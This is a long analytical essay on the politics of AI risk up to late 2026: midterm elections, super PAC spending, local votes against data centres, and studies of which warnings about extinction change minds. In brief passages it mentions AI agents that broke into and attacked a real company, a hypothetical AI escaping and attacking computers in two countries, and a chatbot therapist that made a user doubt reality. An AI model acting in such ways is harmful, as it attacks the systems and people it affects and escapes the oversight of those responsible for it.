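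This is a good objection to longtermism, but many people who fear AI can make their case without counting trillions of future lives. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. That would mean more than 800 million expected deaths among people already alive. His figure is a personal judgement, but anyone who accepts it will still put extinction first. The disagreement is then much more about whether the figure is roughly right than about the moral weight of future generations.

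Müller and Spielkamp also describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave a society unable to cooperate against existential threats. This is very close to the argument for common causes. They object that longtermists neglect such causal chains because these are hard to model.

How far the camps can cooperate depends on the proposed law. Laws that require serious incidents to be reported or protect employees who speak out would help both someone denied a mortgage by faulty software and a researcher worried about loss of control. But limiting the size of training runs would not help the mortgage applicant, and auditing the bank's software would do almost nothing to prevent the arrival of a superintelligence.

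## What have politicians and voters done with these ideas?

Between 2023 and 2026, many American politicians began to warn about AI, but they passed few laws that restrain the companies developing it. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. It is much harder to say how much fear of losing control of AI contributed to either result.

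### How the language changed

Donald Trump moved in the opposite direction to most other politicians. In February 2024, as a candidate, he said AI was maybe the "most dangerous thing out there". In September 2026, as president, he dismissed alarm about AI as a "hoax", according to PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), which praised him for it. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that he also said communities that turned down data centres would end up "backwards and poor".

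Republican senators disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. Ted Cruz of Texas used a hearing in May 2025 to argue for regulating it as lightly as the early internet, and in September he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. That month, Josh Hawley of Missouri told a conservative conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He then joined Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in proposing that developers submit their most advanced systems to government tests, including tests for loss of control.

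Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, first took up AI because of its threat to jobs. In October 2025 he published a report warning that AI could replace almost 100 million American jobs within a decade, and in December he called for a national moratorium on new data centres. By September 2026 he and Steve Bannon were speaking at the same anti-AI event in Washington. Because they agree on almost nothing else, it was harder to dismiss either man's warnings as partisan.

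Campaign advertisements roughly show how far Democrats followed. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation, reports that no Democratic advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Another 387 attacked big technology companies. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) cites a Semafor report that such advertisements ran in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. These figures measure hostility to data centres and their owners, which candidates can express without mentioning superintelligence.

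Some candidates did mention extinction. In his victory speech Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said that technology tycoons were building bunkers and warning that their AI "risks human extinction". Like Jacob Coxon, he was reporting what the developers believe, so he didn't have to defend the claim himself.

After the election, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the Overton window had shifted and that Congress might now seriously consider even a ban on superintelligence. The results support part of this. Manny Rutinel, who made his work on Colorado's AI law central to his campaign, won a swing seat, and at least 17 Democrats who wanted a federal moratorium on data centres took seats from Republicans. Supporting AI regulation or opposing data centres is therefore clearly safe for a Democrat, at least in a good year for the party. Hardly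 anyone in a close race ran on banning superintelligence, so nobody knows how much that would hurt a candidate.

British politicians said less to voters about AI risk. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but in January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published a plan to build data centres and spread AI through the economy faster. By December 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill to set those rules, and that month more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

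### What they enacted

The American laws that bind AI developers come mainly from the states. New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. It requires frontier model developers to publish information about their safety procedures and disclose breaches, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Both laws make it easier to see what companies are doing, but they don't limit how capable an AI may become. Illinois has legislated on particular uses of AI, with a 2024 law against discrimination in hiring and a 2025 law against offering AI as therapy.

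Much of the fighting in Washington was over whether states could pass such laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill, and Cruz, who had championed it, voted with the majority. *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* (Branch and Beller, 2026) reports that after further attempts failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws that it considered "burdensome".

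A federal bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, shows why agreeing that AI is dangerous isn't enough to pass a law. Its supporters thought it would start building the federal machinery needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress to write a better bill would waste time. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and that Republican leaders were also sceptical.

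The White House preferred agreements without legal force. On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remark, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with him on internal controls and outside auditors, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new Super Intelligence Force first met in October and commissioned a report on the risks, including losing control of models.

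Diplomacy went a little further than one might have guessed from Trump's speeches. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. In September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel would help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in both countries, but it wouldn't stop either country from building such a system.

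### Who organised and who paid

The industry's main political group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants one national AI law that overrides state laws. It copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped defeat candidates hostile to that industry in 2024, so its large budget was meant to frighten legislators as well as pay for advertisements.

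Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First in response. It supports candidates of both parties who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, on condition that none of the money went to elections, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network. Much of the money supporting AI regulation therefore came from an AI company and its staff. People who already suspected Anthropic of using safety to hold back its rivals saw this as confirmation, though the candidates Public First helped include some of the toughest regulators in the country.

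Two newer groups appeal to anger at the industry. Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026 with money from AI workers and teachers' unions, wants to make it embarrassing to accept donations from AI companies. Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead, spent money to defeat Republicans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls both groups "AI Populists" and distinguishes them from Public First by what they fear. Public First's donors worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic whoever runs it. The populists object mainly to the people who control it, so public ownership of the AI industry might satisfy them.

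These groups all talked about AI less than one might expect. Most of the industry groups' advertisements in a library of more than 175 don't discuss it as an issue (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Leading the Future's first advertisement for a candidate praised a Texan Republican as a "Trump conservative" and referred only to "promoting American technology investment" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The candidates whom such groups help elect owe them something, even though nobody asked the voters who saw the advertisements about AI policy.

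### Why the spending totals differ

Reports of how much these groups spent range from about $50 million to more than $200 million. Most of these figures can be right at once because they measure different things. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) gives the amounts raised. A syndicated report in NDTV Profit gives spending totals that come at least partly from the groups themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker by the writer Molly White. Gage uses "independent expenditures", which are payments for ads supporting or opposing a candidate. Groups must report these payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, also used FEC records but published five days before the election.

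| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $205 million | Money raised: $125 million by Leading the Future, $80 million by Public First | Scripps News |
| $117 million | Money spent: at least $54 million by Leading the Future, more than $63 million by Public First | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | Stan |
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by all AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November | Gage |
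| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks on primaries | Sledge |

Money raised exceeds money spent partly because Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million in the bank. Totals from the groups themselves are higher than those from FEC records, probably because they include things the FEC doesn't count, such as spending on state elections. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. The network said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the FEC, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The rest may have gone to affiliates or to a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

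Supporters of regulation outspent opponents by both counts. Gage puts the totals at $44.4 million and $27.9 million, while NDTV Profit puts them at $63 million and $54 million. This is surprising given how Leading the Future began, and it weakens the idea that a rich industry is drowning out a few worried scientists. Elon Musk spent far more than either side, putting more than $445 million into the election, mostly for Republicans.

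### Alex Bores and the cost of making an example

The most expensive test came in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written the RAISE Act, was polling in single digits when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The network spent about $8 million against him. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the network argued in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who came second.

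Leading the Future could claim to have defeated Bores, its target. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres, so the district will send to Congress someone who wants much the same AI laws as Bores. We can't tell whether the attacks hurt Bores. They made him famous, and he finished far above where he started, though $15 million of advertising in his favour would also have helped. Encode AI reports that in the same month Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had defied White House pressure over his own AI bill, won his primary.

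The victory also made it embarrassing for donors to support Leading the Future, which had meant to show legislators that regulating AI was politically dangerous. Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the network reported no new donations between July and September. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, distanced himself from it in October.

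It may still have deterred people. Legislators who decided not to write an AI bill because of what happened to Bores would have had no reason to announce it, so nobody can count them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this subject more than the industry's money. That is plausible after November, though he works for a group that wants it to be true.

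### Why the win rates mean little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85 per cent) won in November. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59 per cent) won. The industry side's higher success rate mostly reflects which races each side entered.

Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance. If its money has no effect, we should expect 38 wins from the first set and 4 from the second, or 42 out of 48. Leading the Future got 41. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future entered three that Gage counts as competitive and lost them all.

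Public First's 10 wins are no more informative. If each of its 17 races had been an even contest, it would have won at least 10 by luck about 31 per cent of the time. Its results also followed party lines, since Gage found that the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost. In one Florida district, Public First backed a Republican against Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the industry group Leading the Future had supported. Moskowitz kept his seat, but nearly every Democrat in a close race won that night.

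The two populist groups have the most impressive record, since all 11 of their targets lost. Those targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The national swing can't explain the tenth loss, in which Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, was beaten by another Democrat after Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him. But that is only one race, and incumbents lose to members of their own party for many reasons.

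The industry's most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to FEC records, to defend Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, had called her "Data Center Darline." *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that most of the money arrived in the last weeks, when the seat already looked to be in danger. The spending failed to save Graham's seat, but that doesn't show that the spending or the nickname caused her defeat.

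A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with that of similar candidates in similar districts who received no AI money, but nobody seems to have published one. Both sides cite weaker evidence. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, list at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had called for a federal moratorium on data centres, but they don't say how many such candidates lost. The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), which argues that the industry won, relays a claim that Democrats running for governor did better if they didn't support data-centre bans, but those Democrats may have been running in friendlier states.

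### The votes on data centres

Local ballots produced the clearest result of the night. Voters in ten states decided on measures about data centres, and all but one went against the industry. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counted 40 out of 41, and a week later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, counted 44 out of 45. The counts differ because trackers disagreed about which measures to include and some towns counted slowly. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a proposal for public hearings before large industrial projects. That vote did not approve a data centre.

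Some measures were permanent bans, while others were temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use or purely advisory votes. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed outright bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the opposition was more geographically concentrated than "ten states" suggests.

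These places were also not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people organise only where some residents already object. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on all the measures together, whereas more than 100 million people vote in a national midterm.

Polls make up for this weakness, and they agree with the ballots. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found majorities against data centres among both parties' voters, and in cities, suburbs and rural areas.

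Opposition to data centres began before the AI incidents of 2026. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) cites a group that tracks local protests, which found that protests blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centre projects between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion in roughly the previous ten months. The rise is partly because companies were proposing many more data centres by then. That November, two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity company. One of them, Peter Hubbard, said that voters complained most about the cost of living, with data centres "a very close second".

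### What were voters rejecting?

In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial factor in choosing a candidate for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major one. Campaigners have since quoted the combined figure of 56 per cent. But voters could call any number of issues crucial or major, and more did so for government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so its results don't distinguish voters worried about human extinction from those worried about data centres affecting their water supply.

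AI ranks low when people must choose between issues. According to The Blaze, it came 19th in a survey by The New York Times and Siena, and almost 40 per cent of voters in the exit polls gave the economy as their top concern. Wiblin, who would like Congress to act on AI, guesses in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it was the fourth or fifth largest cause of the swing against Republicans. These results are consistent with AI having anything from a modest influence to almost none, and they don't suggest that it decided who controls Congress.

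Trump and the economy explain the national result better than data centres do. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that Democrats gained in places with few data centres as well as many, and that Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, mainly blamed the war and its effects at home. He thought his party's association with "runaway AI" made a bad year worse. CBS's exit poll also supports this explanation. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre near them, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

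Changing sides late didn't keep Republicans from losing either. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but later announced a halt to new data centre permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the halt existed "in name only", and she beat him. Voters may not have believed him, or they may have voted on other issues.

People could, however, vote for the local measures without helping either party. Utility bills were probably the main reason they did. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter and heard about utility bills and data centres "almost every time". He also called data centres an environmental justice issue, because companies often choose poor and mainly Black communities for them. In a Gallup poll in March, 72 per cent cited the environment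 or their quality of life.

Resentment of big money is harder to separate from the rest, because some of the people who profit from data centres also fund the super PACs. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, thinks data centres represent several fears, including losing one's job, paying more for electricity and being ruled by "Big Tech oligarchs".

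Some evidence suggests that he is right about AI itself. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, and CBS found that people who thought so were also more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Disliking AI could add to people's opposition to data centres, but higher bills could also add to their dislike of AI. A pollster could learn more by asking opponents whether they would accept a data centre that lowered their bills. If most said yes, AI itself would not be the main objection.

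### From data centres to AI development

Blocking one data centre is a poor way to control what companies do in others. When a town bans data centres, companies usually build them in the next county. They can also build abroad, where American voters have no say. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027.

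A company can also settle most of the local complaints by paying for its own power station, reusing its cooling water, building further from houses and giving the town a share of the profits. Some Democrats already prefer such "community benefit agreements" to a moratorium. None of these concessions would make the AI less capable, so a person who fears superintelligence would still object to a silent, solar-powered data centre in an empty desert, though most of the people who voted in Urbana presumably would not.

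Requiring companies to let outsiders test their models before release would not lower electricity bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety and have good reason to welcome the results, but they caution that limits on data centres would not necessarily control AI development.

Larger restrictions could change this. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, and Hinojosa has promised a statewide moratorium. A national moratorium, which Sanders wants, would slow the growth of the computing power that frontier models depend on, whatever its supporters' reasons. But it would also delay the data centres that serve films and bank records, and it wouldn't affect the computers that companies already own. As METR found at Anthropic, a company can also speed up for reasons other than more computing power.

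The two causes are more likely to come together in Congress, where the same politicians benefit from both. Those politicians don't yet agree on what to do. A party insider told Irwin and her colleagues, "There is no plan. It’s just various tribes warring in the dark." The groups they describe include progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, business-friendly Democrats who want milder versions of these policies, and others who would start with disclosure rules or independent audits of frontier models.

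Even if Democrats are united, they will have only 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so they must win over at least four Republicans. Wiblin thinks that is possible, since Hawley and some other Republicans have pushed for action on AI. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Democrats would then need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and, if they hold 250 House seats, 40 in the House. Wiblin expects that majorities this large could form to stop China from stealing American models, and perhaps to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents, but he doubts that they exist for strong limits on AI development itself.

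## Which messages about AI risk change minds?

A warning about extinction can raise people's estimate of the danger within an hour, sometimes within minutes, but there is much less evidence that it leads them to act. In most of the tests below, researchers asked people for their views right after a talk, article or video, and did not check whether anyone later wrote to a politician.

An article about AI can affect a reader in four ways. It can make her think extinction is more likely, want governments to put preventing it ahead of other problems, become more willing to act herself, or support a particular law. Any of these can happen without the others, but campaigners often cite evidence of one as evidence of another.

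### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares of MIRI present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and then took questions. The audience answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched.

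The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median answer moved up one band, from "40–60%" to "60–80%", which looks much larger than the rise in the average mostly because the bands are wide. Fifty-four of the 89 people chose the same band both times.

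| Had heard the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect, since the arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, or by two people, because almost everyone already agreed before Soares began. Strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

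Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a rise in the estimates. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. That result is far more likely if each of them had a 29-in-35 chance of moving up than if each had an even chance:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

Chance therefore explains the rise very poorly. But we can't tell from the ratio whether people changed their views because of Soares's arguments, because they had spent an hour thinking about AI, or because they wanted to agree with the speaker.

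### How to run a better test

Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of their survey's weaknesses, which are common in this field. The audience chose to come, and its median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Researchers could learn how ordinary people react by inviting a random sample of residents to a paid evening lecture without telling them the topic.

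They would also need a control group. They could randomly assign each person to hear Soares or a lecture on an unrelated topic, such as black holes, and then ask both groups the same questions. If estimates rose by 6 points in his audience and by 2 in the other, his talk would account for about 4 points of the rise. A third group could hear a lecture on AI and jobs, which would help settle the argument over what advocates should lead with.

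The Harvard audience gave its second set of answers before going home. A better survey would repeat the AI questions after a month, mixed with others so that people wouldn't connect them with the lecture. Researchers should also follow up with people who drop out. At Harvard, 40 people answered only the first survey. Among them, those who lowered their estimates would have had to outnumber those who raised them by 23 to cancel out the rise, so their absence probably didn't create the rise, though it may have exaggerated it.

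Finally, Soares had a stake in the study he co-wrote, because he also co-wrote the book and gave the talk. Nothing suggests that he altered the results, and he and Kestin report that the experts moved against him. But a researcher with a stake can choose which event to survey and whether to publish. Independent researchers could register their analysis beforehand, publish whatever they found, and test several speakers, including one who thinks Soares is wrong.

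### Articles, videos and arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to make the public aware of such dangers, ran an earlier set of before-and-after tests. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, in which Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had a larger effect than articles. The rise is close to the one at Harvard, but these tests had no control group either, and participants could have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

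Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even less reliable, because it is easy to say yes. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 per cent of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after three minutes of reading, and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. Only 21 per cent said they were "much more concerned".

A survey by AI Impacts, a research group, points to much smaller effects. About 570 people took part, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary that should be treated with some caution. Arguments for AI risk raised their estimates by 1.3 per cent on average. When people also saw counterarguments, they lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections,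 but Soares got to answer them. A debate against a committed opponent would be a harder test, and closer to what a politician hears.

The best evidence that warnings change beliefs comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who found that people who read headlines about extinction became more worried about it than a control group. But warnings can also change beliefs that advocates don't want to change. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI.

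Compulsory safety testing is one of advocates' main demands, so a loss of confidence in it could be a problem for them. Readers who lose that confidence might conclude that governments should ban the technology, or that nothing can be done. The researchers used different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the fall. Their other result is more reassuring for people who worry about word choice. Among 718 people who read neutral articles, describing AI in human terms, as a thing that "thinks", rather than in mechanical ones made little or no difference.

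People can believe that a danger is real and still put other problems first. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and 26 per cent disagreed. Thirty-six per cent of those who disagreed, or about 9 per cent of everyone surveyed, said that other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change. More evidence that AI is dangerous might not persuade them, because they disagree about how high a priority it should be.

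### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that advocates who want a mass movement should stop leading with extinction. They give three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage most easily with things they can relate to their own lives. Research on other subjects has found these effects, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has directly shown them in communication about AI.

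Its new evidence comes from a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages, so they saw each message about three times. From each set, they picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, but it did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

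Forcing people to choose between messages has an advantage over ordinary polls because they can't call every message important. But the method only ranks the messages against each other. It doesn't measure whether any of the 18 would persuade people to protest or even sign a petition. With only three messages per theme, one message can also have a large effect on a theme's score. One about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality was so unpopular that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

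People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So a message about jobs may hold people's attention without leading them to call a senator. This is less of a problem for messages about children's safety, because parents already expect governments to help protect their children from dangerous products.

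Randomly assigning people to different messages would test the claim more directly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* draws on such a trial from March 2026, in which Social Change Lab, a British research group, measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the Harvard survey, but people who say they are willing to act may not do so. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which is about other political issues, researchers gave people in Britain the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address, and compared them with a control group. Advocates could test warnings about AI in the same way.

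Even if concerns about jobs and children bring people into the debate about AI risk, laws that protect against loss of control may not follow. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over chatbots and suicide, for example, will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that the outrage could just as easily lead only to age limits for chatbots.

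### The case for saying extinction first

Soares makes the opposite argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they will treat extinction as an embarrassing topic if you seem embarrassed to mention it, and are more likely to take it seriously if you present it as a serious danger that leading scientists also see. He describes a dinner at which other guests told an elected official that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping people out in as little as three years.

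Soares's main evidence is the praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Even if only half of all such professionals would have praised the book, at least five out of seven would have done so about 23 per cent of the time. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The endorsements also don't show that blunt wording worked better than milder wording would have.

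Soares also disagrees with a friend who helped to draft SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been weaker. Soares thought it wasn't blunt enough. He argues that a bill asking for annual reports from an industry that might kill everyone looks suspicious, and that politicians such as Ted Cruz treated it as ordinary red tape. Soares accepts that he and his friend each took the same events as support for their own view. Newsom's stated objection, that the bill covered only the largest models, doesn't fit either account very well. A fair test would be to send legislators' staff the same bill with one of two explanations, chosen at random, and ask how they would advise their boss.

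One organiser at PauseAI, a group that protests for a halt to AI development, at first favoured the gradual approach but gave it up after about a year. The organiser had expected people to join over any grievance and come to worry about extinction later, much as some people become vegan for the environment and then start to care about animals. But when the people running a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded, and media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The organiser concluded that every action should put extinction at the centre, even a protest about something narrower, such as Google DeepMind breaking a safety commitment.

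This experience is a reason to doubt that recruits will come easily, but it doesn't show that talking about extinction would have recruited those artists any better. Others have had more success. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London protest where picture-book authors and illustrators, angry that AI was copying their work, marched in the same coalition as PauseAI. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI activist estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group still tries to keep extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists. Nobody seems to have checked whether those members later become more concerned about extinction, though PauseAI could find out by asking new members what worries them most and asking again a year later.

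### Which side has the better evidence?

The two sides are partly describing different audiences. Soares's stories come from officials, retired generals and economists, who are used to thinking about national dangers and can act on them. Trippenbach and colleagues tested the general public. It may be wise to speak bluntly about extinction in a senator's office and to begin with AI's effects on children at a school meeting, as long as the speaker hides nothing in either place. A listener who later feels tricked may stop trusting the campaign.

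Leading with extinction has the stronger record of changing beliefs, since several tests show that it makes people think extinction more likely, and there is no comparable evidence that talking about jobs does. The idea that AI could cause extinction has also spread further than Trippenbach and colleagues expected. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly surveyed about 300 Americans, asking them to name three possible causes of human extinction. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7 per cent included AI in December 2022, 24 per cent in December 2025, and 34 per cent after the summer of 2026. The last rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact level means little because some people don't take the question seriously.

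People say they are more willing to act in response to messages about nearer harms than to messages about catastrophe, but this result only measures what they say they would do. The test also predates the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2025, loss of control was still hypothetical, but a year later advocates could point to agents that had attacked a real company, so there was less of a contrast between catastrophic risks and concrete harms.

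Newer tests make use of this. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The story that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the break-in, and finally to future catastrophes. This order is probably the most promising answer to the dispute, because it leaves out none of these topics and starts with concerns most listeners already have. But focus groups are small, so confirming that the order matters would take a randomised test comparing it with the reverse.

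The effect of a message's topic is also easy to confuse with the effect of its vividness. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that stories about individual people, and comparisons that are easy to picture, may raise concern more than abstract argument does. Comparing a moving story about a child with a dry sentence about extinction would therefore be an unfair test of extinction as a topic. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the style of their messages and thought the theme mattered more.

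### From worry to support for a law

Neither side has shown that its message produces much support for a specific policy. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining. This suggests that fear of unemployment may not be enough by itself to make people demand laws.

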